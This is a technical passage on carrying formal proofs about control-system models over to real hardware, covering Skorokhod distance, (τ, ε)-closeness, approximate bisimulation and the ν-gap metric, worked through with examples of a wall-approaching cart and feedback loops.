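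The proof relies on the retiming r, which maps the model's time axis onto the hardware's without changing the order of events. Suppose that in the model Q holds until R occurs at time t. The hardware's output at r(t) is within δ of the model's output at t, so the relaxed R holds in the hardware at r(t). Any earlier hardware time is r(u) for some u before t, because r is increasing and reaches every hardware time. Q holds in the model at u, so the relaxed Q holds in the hardware at r(u).

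The times s and t may each move by up to δ, so the interval between them can grow or shrink by up to 2δ, and "until" within [a, b] becomes "until" within [a − 2δ, b + 2δ]. A deadline counted from the start of the run loosens by only δ, because every retiming maps the start of one trace to the start of the other.

After scaling, a single δ bounds both the time error and the value error here. But the proof uses the two errors separately, so any retiming works if it shifts time by at most τ and leaves a value error of at most ε. Engineers can choose a different retiming for each requirement. For the late cart, the obvious choice removes the whole delay, which gives τ = 0.1 s and almost no value error.

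With that retiming, "always keep at least 0.40 m from the wall" transfers to the hardware unchanged because it has no time bounds to relax. "Stop within 3 s" becomes "stop within 3.1 s", so if 3 s is a firm limit, we have to prove that the model stops within 2.9 s. Under the pointwise theorem, the deadline would stay the same, but the speed limit that defines "stop" would be relaxed. If the cart brakes at 2 m/s², a 0.1 s delay makes its speed differ from the model's by up to 0.2 m/s. A requirement to be below 0.05 m/s within 3 s would then transfer only as "below 0.25 m/s within 3 s".

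The 2δ term can be pessimistic. Consider the requirement that whenever the cart comes within 1 m of the wall, it slows to 0.5 m/s within 1 s. For the hardware, the theorem relaxes that deadline to 1.2 s. If the real cart is uniformly 0.1 s late, the interval between the two events is still 1 s, but the theorem adds the extra 0.2 s anyway because it uses only the size of the largest shift.

This requirement also has a trigger, and relaxing a formula makes its triggers stricter. "If Q, then R" means "not Q, or R", and relaxing "not Q" makes Q count as true in fewer situations. With a position error of up to 0.25 m, a hardware cart 0.9 m from the wall may correspond to a model cart at 1.15 m, which did not have to slow down. The hardware is therefore guaranteed to slow down only once it comes within 0.75 m of the wall.

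In the aircraft study by Deshmukh and colleagues, the pitch angle of the original design settles in about 2.5 s. With a controller that samples every 0.3 s, the largest distance found is about 0.2 s and 0.03 rad, so by the theorem the sampled version settles within about 2.7 s, into a band 0.03 rad wider on each side. With sampling every 0.5 s, the figures are about 3.3 s and 0.12 rad. These figures hold for the inputs the search tried.

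Their fuel-control study comes closer to transferring a proof. Verification tools could not handle the strongly nonlinear model, but some could handle its polynomial approximation. The largest distance found between the two models was 0.31. If no untried input gives a larger distance, a property proved for the approximation would also hold for the nonlinear model, with its deadlines extended by about 0.16 s and its limits widened by 3% of the target ratio.

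### A relaxation worked by hand

Take the predicate |α₁| + |α₂| ≤ 20 from one of the examples by Deshmukh and colleagues. If α₁ and α₂ each move by at most δ, each absolute value grows by at most δ, so K(δ) = 2δ and the relaxed predicate is

|α₁| + |α₂| ≤ 20 + 2δ.

For δ = 0.5, the limit rises from 20 to 21. The paper prints 20 + 4δ, but its own definition gives 20 + 2δ. The error is harmless because the looser limit still holds. If δ bounds the straight-line distance between the outputs, α₁ and α₂ can't both be off by the full δ, so their sum grows by at most 1.41δ instead of 2δ.

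Two other slips in the same example matter more. The limit in the trigger predicate α₁ + 10α₂ > 3 should rise to 3 + 11δ, but the paper lowers it to 3 − 22δ. The resulting property would guarantee a response in situations where the model never had to respond.

The other concerns a time bound. In the example, the squares of the three pairwise delays between three events must add up to at most d. The paper's appendix correctly derives the relaxed bound d + 12δ² + 4√3 · δ√d, which is about 11.2 s² for d = 9 s² and δ = 0.1 s. The example omits the last term and gets 9.12 s², which is too low. If consecutive events are 1.22 s apart in the model, and the hardware produces the first one 0.1 s early and the last one 0.1 s late, the sum is about 10.5 s².

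### Closeness that ignores order

(τ, ε)-closeness matches each point separately, so the argument for "until" fails, because a hardware moment before R may be matched to a model moment after R. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for rewriting a formula that the model satisfies into one that a (τ, ε)-close system satisfies. These rules must change the formula's structure. For example, "Q until R" is rewritten to require that, at every moment, Q has held at least once in the preceding 2τ, until a moment from which R follows within 2τ.

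Gazda and Mousavi (2020) consider these rules too lax and propose tighter ones in *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance*. The table compares what carries over to the hardware for a single predicate p. In every column after the first, p is the predicate with its value relaxed.

| Proved for the model | Skorokhod distance below δ | (τ, ε)-closeness, 2014 rules | (τ, ε)-closeness, 2020 rules |
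|---|---|---|---|
| p throughout [a, b] | p throughout [a + 2δ, b − 2δ] | From a + 2τ to b − 2τ, p at least once in the next 2τ | p throughout [a + τ, b − τ] |
| p at least once in [a, b] | p at least once in [a − 2δ, b + 2δ] | p at least once between a − 2τ and b + 4τ | p at least once in [a − τ, b + τ] |

If a and b count from the start of the run, the Skorokhod column loses δ instead of 2δ.

For the cart with τ = 0.1 s, the 2014 rule in the first row guarantees only that the cart is clear of the wall at least once in every 0.2 s. At 2 m/s, it could hit the wall in between. The 2020 rule guarantees that the cart stays clear throughout. Any hardware sample between a + τ and b − τ matches a model sample less than τ away, hence between a and b, where p held. The two values differ by less than ε, so the relaxed p holds for the hardware sample. The looser 2014 rules have the advantage that their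 conclusion holds from every hardware sample that matches the model's starting sample, not just from the same moment.

An "always" property carries over only if every hardware sample has a matching model sample, whereas an "eventually" property needs a matching hardware sample for the model sample at which the event happened. The definition of closeness therefore requires matches in both directions. For "always keep clear" and "stop within 3 s", (τ, ε)-closeness works as well as the Skorokhod distance. For the late cart, the first property again carries over unchanged, and the second carries over with its time limit loosened by 0.1 s.

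(τ, ε)-closeness and the Skorokhod distance give different results for requirements about order. The cart that rolls back from 1.00 m to 0.90 m is (τ, ε)-close to the steadily advancing model for τ just above 0.1 s and any positive ε. The model satisfies "once past 0.99 m, never again below 0.95 m", but the hardware violates it. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, relaxing the formula's position limits by ε is not enough for the hardware to satisfy it. The requirement transfers only if it excludes a short period after the cart passes 0.99 m. The Skorokhod distance between the two traces is at least 0.05 m, and the hardware satisfies the requirement when the 0.95 m limit is lowered by that much.

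Gazda and Mousavi also show that the converse fails under the 2014 rules. In their counterexample, the hardware satisfies the relaxed version of every formula that the model satisfies, but the two are not close. Each trace has five true-or-false samples, and τ is slightly longer than the sampling period. The model's second and third samples are true, while the hardware's only true sample is the fourth. The traces are not close because the model's second sample has no partner within τ.

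Under their own relaxation rules, hardware that satisfies the relaxed version of every formula the model satisfies must match the model within τ and ε, because any mismatch gives a formula that the model satisfies and whose relaxed version the hardware fails. If the model's output v at time t has no match in the hardware, the formula is "at time t, the output is exactly v". Its relaxed version is "at some moment within τ of t, the output is within ε of v", which the hardware fails. If a hardware output w at time t has no match in the model, the formula is "from t − τ to t + τ, the output is more than ε away from w". Its relaxed version is "at time t, the output is not w", which the hardware fails because its output at t is w.

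Their result in the other direction, from closeness to formulas, needs a correction because the printed rule for "until", which also determines "eventually", is wrong for windows longer than 2τ. If R must occur within 3 s and occurs only at the very start, the printed rule requires it between τ and 3 s + τ, so hardware whose trace is identical to the model's would fail. The second row of the table therefore uses their rule for short windows, which follows directly from the definition of closeness and is also valid for long windows.

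### Requirements that do not survive

A proof that a continuous output takes an exact value doesn't transfer to the hardware. A requirement that the cart park at exactly 2.00 m has a margin of zero at best, so the proof only guarantees that the real cart parks within ε of 2.00 m. The order of discrete outputs, however, transfers exactly. Deshmukh and colleagues treat two different sets of true propositions as infinitely far apart, so if the distance between model and hardware is finite, both go through the same sequence of sets. If third gear engages before fourth in the model, it also does so in the hardware, though the timing can shift.

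If the model meets a requirement with no margin, the proof guarantees only that the hardware meets a looser version of it. To keep a hardware cart at least 0.40 m from the wall when its position can differ from the model's by up to 0.25 m, engineers have to prove that the model stays at least 0.65 m away.

The duration of the comparison also limits which properties transfer. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) expresses closeness as a temporal formula over two traces at once, and notes that "always within ε of each other" does not force the traces to cover the same period. A hardware recording that ends after 2 s can pass such a check while the cart is still moving, so passing does not show that the cart satisfies "stop within 3 s".

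Every recording is finite, so a requirement with no end time needs a proof that bounds the distance for all time. Such a bound may not exist. If the hardware's clock runs 1% slow, the cart is 0.1 s late after 10 s and 36 s late after an hour. The timing error is bounded over any finite run, but it grows without limit as the run gets longer.

Stability is a requirement of this kind. Engineers may have proved that the model cart converges to 2.00 m. If the hardware cart keeps swinging 0.20 m to either side of that point, it stays within 0.25 m of the model once the model has settled, but it never converges. The bound guarantees only that the hardware ends up within ε of wherever the model settles, which is enough for some machines.

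The distance also covers only the outputs that engineers compare. If they compare only positions, a proof that the model's motor stays below 80 °C does not transfer. Neither does a proved speed limit, though this is easier to overlook. A cart that shudders by 1 cm around the model's path 20 times a second stays within 1 cm of the model's position, but its speed can differ from the model's by up to 1.26 m/s. To transfer a speed limit, engineers have to include speed among the outputs and bound its error as well.

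### What a failed test means

If the model clears the wall by 0.40 m and the hardware overshoots the limit by 0.10 m, the subtraction theorem implies that the traces were at least 0.50 m apart at some moment. A test with a tolerance of 0.25 m would catch that gap. But traces can also be 0.50 m apart without a violation, as when the cart brakes half a metre earlier than its model.

The formulas Gazda and Mousavi use to expose a mismatch help explain why. When hardware fails a closeness test, there is always some property of the model that the hardware doesn't satisfy, even after the property is relaxed. For a cart, that property might be "at 2.0 s, the position is exactly 1.37 m". This is a fact about one simulated run, not a requirement anyone set, and it may have nothing to do with the wall.

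Engineers sometimes expect a system to differ from its model. Abbas and colleagues describe a microchip design to which engineers add circuits that save the contents of memory before part of the chip powers down and restore them afterwards. The modified chip's state differs from the original's for a while, which is acceptable if the two agree again within a set time. The modified chip can fail a strict closeness test but would pass a test for that condition.

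After a failed test, engineers can still compute the requirement's margin directly on the hardware's trace. If the margin is positive, that run was safe, but the proof about the model no longer carries over to other runs at that tolerance.

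## Proving a distance from the equations: approximate bisimulation

The transfer theorems apply only if every hardware run stays close to some model trace. A search over test inputs cannot prove this. If engineers have equations for both systems, they can sometimes prove a bound on the distance between them that holds for every permitted input and for all time. One way is approximate bisimulation, which compares the systems' states instead of their recorded traces.

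### Exact simulation and bisimulation

The idea comes from computer science, where a transition system consists of states, labelled transitions between them, and an observation for each state, meaning the part of it that is visible from outside. In the standard definition, which Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, take as their starting point, a simulation of system A by system B is a set R of pairs of states such that, for every pair (a, b) in R,

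- a and b have the same observation;
- for every transition from a to some a′, there is a transition from b to some b′ with the same label, and (a′, b′) is again in R.

B simulates A if R pairs every initial state of A with some initial state of B. Starting from such a pair, B can match every step A takes. R is a bisimulation if A can also match every step B takes, using the same pairs.

Matching step by step is a stronger condition than having the same traces. Suppose a cart drives to a junction and turns left or right. In system A, both turns are possible at the junction. In system B, a hidden setting fixes the turn at the start. Both systems have the same two traces, but B does not simulate A, because when A reaches the junction, B is already in a state that allows only one turn, and A can take the other. Girard and Pappas note that the difference disappears for deterministic systems.

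An STL requirement concerns individual traces, so equal sets of traces would be enough to transfer it. The stronger relation is useful because it is easier to check. For finite systems, checking whether a given R is a simulation takes polynomial time, while comparing the full sets of traces takes much more computation. For most infinite systems, comparing the sets of traces is infeasible.

A physical system fits this framework if the labels are durations. The system has a transition labelled t from x to x′ if some permitted disturbance takes it from x to x′ in t seconds. Matching transitions have the same label, so approximate bisimulation compares the two systems at the same moment, and a delay counts as an error, as it does for the pointwise distance.

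Exact bisimulation almost never holds between a model and a machine. Nobody knows a friction coefficient exactly, so the outputs will eventually differ unless some input makes up the difference. For example, if ẋ = −x and ẋ = −1.1x both start at 1, their values after one second are 0.368 and 0.333. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the answer "not bisimilar" also doesn't show how large the difference is.

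### Allowing an error of ε

Girard and Pappas relax the first condition, requiring the observations of a and b to be within ε of each other rather than equal. The condition on transitions stays the same, and setting ε = 0 gives back the exact definition.

If B simulates A with precision ε, then for every trace of A there is a trace of B that stays within ε of it at every moment. When A is the hardware and B is the model, this is the premise of the subtraction theorem. Approximate bisimulation also requires that the hardware can match the model, but this second condition is unnecessary for transferring a proof about all of the model's traces.

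Precisions add up along a chain of models, like the tolerances in Mohaqeqi and Mousavi's relation. Girard and Pappas define the distance between two systems as the smallest precision for which they are approximately bisimilar. This distance is never smaller than the distance between the systems' sets of traces, so using it in the subtraction is safe, though sometimes pessimistic.

### Bisimulation functions

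Continuous systems have infinitely many pairs of states, so engineers can't list every pair in R. They look instead for a bisimulation function V(x₁, x₂), which assigns a number to each pair. V must be at least as large as the difference between the two outputs. For any disturbance to one system, there must also be a disturbance to the other that keeps V from growing.

Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, turn this into conditions on derivatives. Let q be a differentiable function of both states, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs, and let dq/dt be the rate at which q changes as both systems run. Then V = √q is a bisimulation function if, for all pairs of states,

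- q(x₁, x₂) ≥ |y₁ − y₂|²;
- max over u₁ of ( min over u₂ of dq/dt ) ≤ 0;
- max over u₂ of ( min over u₁ of dq/dt ) ≤ 0.

The order of "max" and "min" lets us choose u₂ after seeing u₁. This is fine when the second system is a model, since we can pick its disturbance to suit what happened to the hardware, but it would be a problem if the second system were a real machine that had to respond to a gust it could not measure.

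The level set of state pairs with V ≤ ε is an ε-approximate bisimulation. The outputs of each pair differ by at most ε, and whatever one system does next, the other can respond in a way that keeps V at or below ε. To find ε, we pair each initial state of either system with the initial state of the other that gives the smallest V, then take the largest of these values.

### Finding a function

For linear systems ẋᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ + Bᵢuᵢ with outputs yᵢ = Cᵢxᵢ, Girard and Pappas look for functions of the form

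V(x) = max( α, √(xᵀMx) ),

where x contains both states. The square root covers the initial difference, which dies out, and α covers the lasting difference that the inputs cause. If A is the block-diagonal matrix of A₁ and A₂, and C = [C₁, −C₂], the matrix M has to satisfy

M ≥ CᵀC and AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0

for some λ > 0. The first inequality makes √(xᵀMx) at least as large as the output difference. The second makes it shrink at a rate of at least λ when there are no inputs. Both are linear matrix inequalities once λ is fixed, and standard solvers handle these efficiently. Then α must be at least 1/λ times the fastest rate at which the inputs can push √(xᵀMx) up, assuming that we always choose the best response. Above α, the shrinking outweighs the push.

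Such a function exists for any two stable linear systems with bounded inputs and the same kind of output. Any two such systems are therefore approximately bisimilar for some ε, even if they have little else in common, so the result is useful only if ε is small.

The distance between unstable systems is harder to bound. Starting from 0.01, ẋ = x reaches 1.48 after five seconds and ẋ = 1.1x reaches 2.45, and the difference keeps growing. Girard and Pappas can still prove a finite bound if the unstable parts of the two systems are exactly bisimilar, a condition that measured parameters rarely meet.

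For nonlinear systems with polynomial equations, a solver can instead look for coefficients that make the polynomial in each required inequality a sum of squares, which can't be negative. *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Smith, Yin and Arcak, 2019) uses this method to find a simulation function, the one-directional version of V, together with the controller that makes a complex system follow a simple one. *Approximate Simulation for Template-Based Whole-Body Control* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) reported that the method did not scale to systems as large as legged robots.

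Bisimulation functions can also come from incremental stability, the property that any two runs of the same system approach each other if their inputs agree. Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, considers a function V with V(x, x′) ≥ |x − x′| whose rate of change is at most −λV + γ|u − u′|. It follows that

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ e^(−λt) V(x(0), x′(0)) + (γ/λ) · max |u − u′|.

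If V is at most 0.1 at the start, another run with the same inputs stays within 0.1 of the simulated one forever, so one simulation bounds infinitely many runs. Tabuada, Ames and colleagues (2007) also use incremental stability to bound the error of a reduced model.

Girard's bound concerns two runs of one system, but it can also relate a model to hardware. We write the hardware's equation as the model's plus a discrepancy and treat the discrepancy as part of the input. If the discrepancy never exceeds D, it adds at most γD/λ to the difference between the runs. We still have to establish D, and the bound requires incremental stability, which many stable systems lack. For example, every run of ẋ = x − x³ settles to a constant value, but runs that start just above and just below zero end up at 1 and −1.

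### The same input, or one chosen to compensate

Let x be the speed of a cart in m/s and u the motor command, which lies between −1 and 1. The hardware has 10% more drag than the model:

- model: ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁;
- hardware: ẋ₂ = −1.1x₂ + u₂.

Both start at rest and receive the same command. Subtracting the equations gives the rate of change of the difference e = x₁ − x₂:

ė = −x₁ + 1.1x₂ = −e + 0.1x₂.

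Drag limits the hardware to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 m/s at full command, so the term 0.1x₂ never exceeds 0.0909 in magnitude, and |e| shrinks whenever it is above 0.0909. So V = max(0.0909, |x₁ − x₂|) never grows, and the speeds stay within about 0.091 m/s of each other for every command signal and for all time. No smaller bound holds, because the speeds approach 1 and 0.909 m/s under a constant full command. Girard's inequality gives the same bound, with λ = γ = 1 and 0.1x₂ as the discrepancy.

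The limit on the hardware's speed is essential because if both carts could be travelling at 10 m/s, their speeds would be equal at that moment but would start to diverge at 1 m/s per second.

If we may choose the hardware's command separately, we can set u₂ = u₁ + 0.1x₂. The extra command cancels the extra drag, the hardware's equation becomes ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₁, and the difference vanishes. The hardware therefore simulates the model exactly, provided its motor accepts the commands of up to 1.1 needed near 1 m/s. If the motor's limit is 1, the hardware can't go faster than 0.909 m/s, and a difference of up to 0.091 m/s remains.

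The definitions of Girard and Pappas allow this freedom because their labels record only how much time passes. This freedom can hide serious faults. Suppose the hardware has the right drag but its motor is wired backwards, so that ẋ₂ = −x₂ − u₂. The hardware is exactly bisimilar to the model, because choosing u₂ = −u₁ makes the two equations identical. Under the same command, however, the speeds can differ by almost 2 m/s. With a controller that sets u = −2x within the motor's limits, the model cart comes to rest, but even the slightest push makes the hardware cart accelerate towards full speed.

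We may choose the model's input separately from the hardware's if it represents a disturbance, and Girard and Pappas treat their inputs as internal disturbances. If the proof covers every gust up to some strength, it doesn't matter which gust in the model reproduces the hardware's motion. But the controller computes motor commands, and nobody adjusts them to make the hardware agree with the model. Hardware validation therefore needs a bound for matched commands, with only the disturbances chosen freely. In the conditions on q, the commands must be equal on both sides, and the inequality must hold for every command.

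Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Towards composition of conformant systems*, build this into the labels, which contain both the input signal and its duration. When they apply the framework to systems with jumps, labels with different input signals are infinitely far apart, so the second system must receive the same signal, though the times at which it jumps or stops may differ by up to τ. They prove that a simulation of this kind implies that the traces are close in both time and value, and they give a condition under which the simulation still holds when the systems are part of a feedback loop.

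A bound that assumes both carts receive the same input does not cover a closed loop. Once the carts' speeds differ, their measurements differ too, and the controller no longer sends them the same command.

### What to do without the hardware's equations

Deshmukh and colleagues object that this method requires full knowledge of both systems' dynamics, so it can't be used when one of them is a physical component with unknown equations. They add that suitable functions are extremely hard to find for complex models, and they conclude that bisimulation has been of limited practical use. Their first objection rules out applying the method directly to hardware. But their own case studies all compared two simulations, so the obstacle there was the complexity of the models rather than unknown equations.

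The method is still useful for comparing two models. In an example by Girard and Pappas, computing the reachable set of a 100-dimensional linear system took 51 seconds. A six-dimensional approximation took less than one second, including the calculation of ε, but ε was too large to prove that the original system was safe. A ten-dimensional approximation took about four seconds, and its ε was small enough to prove safety. The six-dimensional approximation might have been enough if the original system had stayed further from the unsafe region. For a physical machine, this makes the detailed model faster to verify, but the margin between the reachable set and the unsafe region must also cover any error between that model and the hardware.

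Hierarchical control is another application, and there engineers want a separately chosen input. They plan a motion for a simple system, then use a rule called the interface function to compute commands that make the complex system follow that motion. In the cart example, the interface function is u₂ = u₁ + 0.1x₂.

Kurtz and colleagues apply this to a simulated Valkyrie, a humanoid robot with 30 degrees of freedom. The planner uses an inverted pendulum whose state is the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, six numbers in total. An intermediate model keeps only the three position coordinates, and the whole body follows that model. The interface compensates for gravity, pulls the centre of mass towards its planned position and damps the joints.

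To obtain ε, they construct a function V that decreases whenever it exceeds c/(2ακ), where α and κ are positive constants and c bounds the combined effect of the planned motion, outside forces and the robot's own movement. V is also at least β times the squared tracking error for some constant β. Once V is below the threshold it stays there, so the error is at most

ε = √( c/(2αβκ) ).

The theorem assumes that the robot's state stays within a bounded set, and c is the worst case over that set. Kurtz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes ε hard to compute in advance and describe the bound as conservative. In their simulations, the robot coped better with pushes, uneven ground and modelling errors than under a standard controller, and it could walk with its legs nearly straight. These results support the controller design more than the numerical guarantee. The theorem treats modelling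 errors as outside forces, so on a physical robot the bound would also depend on how large the forces left out of the model can be.

An interface can also produce commands that the machine cannot carry out, such as the cart's command of 1.1. *Formal Connections between Template and Anchor Models via Approximate Simulation* (2019), an earlier paper on walking robots, notes that its basic simulation relation ignores joint limits, torque limits and the constraints on contact with the ground. The paper therefore translates the contact constraints into limits on the simple model's plan.

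Even if the complex system can follow the simple system's plans, a proof about everything the simple system can do may not hold for the complex one, because it might also do other things. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) sets two separate requirements. The complex system must be able to follow the simple one with a bounded error, and the simple one must be able to reproduce the complex one's outputs within a chosen range.

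Recent work replaces the missing equations with data. *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) constructs reduced models and simulation functions for linear systems whose matrices are unknown. Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Data to Hierarchical Control*, do so from a single noisy recording of a system that obeys x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), where A and B are unknown and w is a disturbance. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that includes linear matrix inequalities, yields the reduced model, the simulation function S and the interface together. For every state of the two systems and every input û to the reduced model, there must be an input u to the real system such that, whatever the disturbance,

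S(next states) ≤ κ · S(current states) + ρ|û|² + ψ, with 0 < κ < 1.

Here u has to work without knowledge of the disturbance, as it must on a real machine. If S is also at least α times the squared output difference, then at every step the outputs differ by at most

√( S(initial states)/α + (ρ · max|û|² + ψ) / (α(1 − κ)) ).

Suppose S starts at zero, α is 1 and ρ · max|û|² + ψ is 0.001. The bound is 0.10 for κ = 0.9 but 0.32 for κ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for a system that corrects its errors slowly.

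The recording must be varied enough to separate the effects of the inputs from those of the states, which takes at least as many time steps as there are states and inputs combined. For a cart with four state variables and two inputs, the minimum is only six steps. The method also makes more demanding assumptions, namely that the system is linear, that sensors measure every state variable, and that engineers know a bound on the disturbance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes full state measurements as a common requirement for identifying such relations from data. Samari and colleagues suggest using physical insight to choose a conservative disturbance bound, because engineers cannot determine the disturbance from the recording. Their guarantee applies only when the interface supplies the commands, so it does not bound how far the hardware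 would stray from the reduced model if both received the same input.

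## How plant-model error changes in a feedback loop

The two carts' speeds stay within 0.091 m/s of each other as long as both receive the same command. Suppose instead that each cart has its own controller, which sets u = K(r − x), where r is the desired speed. The difference e = x₁ − x₂ then obeys

ė = −(1 + K)e + 0.1x₂,

so as long as neither motor reaches its limit, the speeds stay within 0.091/(1 + K) of each other. For K = 4 that is 0.018 m/s, a fifth of the earlier bound. The hardware still has 10% too much drag, but the controller now corrects most of its effect.

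Feedback can also do the opposite and turn a barely visible error into an unstable loop.

### Plants that agree until someone closes the loop

Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* has an example of each kind, and a software tutorial, JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, computes both. The examples use three plants, written as transfer functions in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time:

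- the simple plant, 100/(s + 1), which means ẏ = −y + 100u;
- the lagged plant, 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), which is the simple plant behind two lags of 0.025 s each, as a slow motor and a slow amplifier might cause;
- the unstable plant, 100/(s − 1), which means ẏ = y + 100u.

If the command jumps from 0 to 1, the simple plant's output rises to 100. The lagged plant's output is never more than 4.5 behind, and with a little measurement noise their recordings are hard to tell apart. The unstable plant's output reaches about 14,700 after five seconds and is still accelerating.

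Now connect each plant to the controller u = r − y, which engineers call unit feedback. The simple plant becomes ẏ = −101y + 100r and settles at 0.99r within a few hundredths of a second. The unstable plant becomes ẏ = −99y + 100r and settles almost as fast, at 1.01r. The behaviour of the lagged plant depends on the roots of

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101.

By Routh's criterion, a loop whose characteristic polynomial is a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, with positive coefficients, is stable exactly when a₂a₁ > a₃a₀. Here a₂a₁ is 0.0532 and a₃a₀ is 0.0631, so the loop is unstable. It oscillates about seven times a second, and the amplitude doubles roughly every half second.

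Open-loop comparison therefore ranks the hardware candidates in the wrong order. JuliaControl also computes a standard open-loop measure, the largest gain of the difference between two plants. It is 4.84 for the simple and lagged plants and infinite for the simple and unstable plants.

### The gap, the ν-gap and the stability margin

Since the 1980s, control theorists have had distances that rank such pairs correctly. One is the gap metric, which compares the graphs of two plants. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) defines a plant's graph as the set of all its bounded input-output pairs. This definition makes a feedback-relevant comparison possible. It covers unstable plants too, because some inputs keep their outputs bounded. The gap is small when the two graphs, viewed as subspaces, point in nearly the same direction.

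Vinnicombe's ν-gap is a later variant of the gap metric. *Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Lanzon and Papageorgiou, 2009) describes it as easier to calculate and less conservative, and mentions successful flight tests, on a Harrier aircraft, of controllers whose designers had drawn on the two theories. The choice between the metrics may matter little in practice. In an example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the gap is 0.1391 and the ν-gap is 0.1390.

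Let P(iω) be the complex number that describes how a plant amplifies and shifts a sine wave of frequency ω. The ν-gap between P₁ and P₂ is

δ = max over ω of |P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that 1 + P₁(s)P₁(−s) and 1 + P₂(s)P₁(−s) have the same number of zeros with positive real part. Otherwise the ν-gap is 1, its largest possible value.

The stability margin b of a plant P with a linear controller C looks much the same:

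b = min over ω of |1 + PC| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²)),

or 0 if the loop is unstable. (This margin belongs to a control loop and has nothing to do with the margin of an STL requirement.) The theorem is that if C stabilizes the model and δ < b, then C also stabilizes the hardware.

The formulas for δ and b show why. A loop on the edge of instability has PC = −1 at some frequency, so P equals −1/C there. Substituting −1/C for P₂ in the formula for δ turns its fraction into the one in b. So b is the distance from the model to the nearest plant response that would destabilize the loop, and a hardware plant closer to the model than b can't have such a response. The condition on the zeros rules out hardware that already makes the loop unstable. For example, with a gain of 0.1 instead of 100, the fraction in δ for the simple and unstable plants never exceeds 0.2, although unit feedback is now too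 weak to stabilize the unstable plant.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, also gives the standard bound on how much margin the hardware keeps:

arcsin b(hardware) ≥ arcsin b(model) − arcsin δ.

For the simple plant under unit feedback, b is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The fraction for the simple and unstable plants is 200/(10,001 + ω²), which is largest at ω = 0, so δ is 0.02. The theorem guarantees that the unstable plant's loop is stable with a margin of at least 0.693, and direct calculation gives 0.700.

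For the simple and lagged plants, the fraction peaks at 0.89, at about 65 radians per second. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, gets the same value and remarks that Åström and Murray print 0.98 for no clear reason. JuliaControl's value of 0.888 supports Frank's. Both 0.89 and 0.98 are above 0.71, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, and the loop is unstable.

But a loop can fail the test and still be stable. If we weaken the feedback to u = 0.2(r − y), Routh's criterion shows that the loop with the lagged plant is stable, as it is for any feedback gain below 0.84. The ν-gap is still 0.89, because it depends only on the plants, but b falls to 0.21, so the test fails by a wider margin even though the loop is now stable.

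We can fix this by measuring the output in units five times as large, which lowers the plant's gain from 100 to 20 and raises the controller's from 0.2 to 1. The physical system is unchanged, but the ν-gap is now 0.52, which is less than the new margin of 0.71, so the theorem guarantees stability.

| Hardware plant | Feedback gain | ν-gap from simple plant | Margin b of model loop | Guaranteed stable? | Actually stable? |
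|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Lagged | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | No | No |
| Lagged | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| Lagged, output in larger units | 0.2 (1 in new units) | 0.52 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |

*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) states the theorem in a form that explains this pessimism. All controllers whose margin on the model exceeds β stabilize the hardware if and only if the ν-gap is at most β. The ν-gap is therefore the smallest threshold that guarantees stability for every controller whose margin exceeds it, though a particular controller may stabilize the hardware with a smaller margin. Lanzon and Papageorgiou construct other distances for other kinds of model error, and one of these is much more useful than the ν-gap in their example of a lightly damped plant.

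Computing δ requires the hardware's frequency response, which nobody has in advance. Guerrero and colleagues therefore estimate δ by experiment. In each round, they apply the same input to the model and the hardware, find the frequencies where the fraction is largest, and concentrate the next input there. In simulations of gas turbines with measurement noise, the estimate settled near the correct 0.217 after about 60 rounds for one pair of systems, and near 0.332 after about 100 rounds for another.

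Each round used 9,000 samples taken 0.05 s apart, for a total of seven and a half minutes, so 100 rounds on a real turbine would take more than twelve hours. Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a controller tuned for one turbine in the second pair may suit the other, but they acknowledge that a guarantee would need a margin above 0.332, and they did not compute the margin.

### What a small gap does not guarantee

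The theorem guarantees stability, which concerns long-run behaviour, but it doesn't bound how many metres the hardware can stray in the first three seconds. For example, with a feedback gain of 0.8, the lagged plant's loop is stable but rings at about six cycles a second, and the ringing takes two and a half seconds to shrink to about a third of its initial amplitude. A cart that behaved like this could hit the wall even though its loop is stable.

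The theory also doesn't cover limits on the command. Suppose |u| can't exceed 1. The ν-gap between the simple plant and the unstable one is still 0.02, but from y = 150 only the simple plant returns to zero, which it does on its own. The unstable plant's output keeps growing, because even at full opposite command ẏ = 150 − 100 = 50.

The two metrics and the margin b apply to linear plants and controllers whose equations don't change over time. Wafi warns against computing b for a neural network by putting the network in place of C. Engineers can instead linearize the network around an operating point, but the result then holds only for small deviations from that point.

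In Wafi's simulations of a plant that takes minutes to respond, a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning on a delay-free version of the plant worked with delays of up to about 20 s. The ν-gap from the delay-free plant was 0.21 for a delay of 10 s and 0.42 for 25 s. These results don't justify a ν-gap threshold between those values, because there is no margin for the network to compare the gap with.

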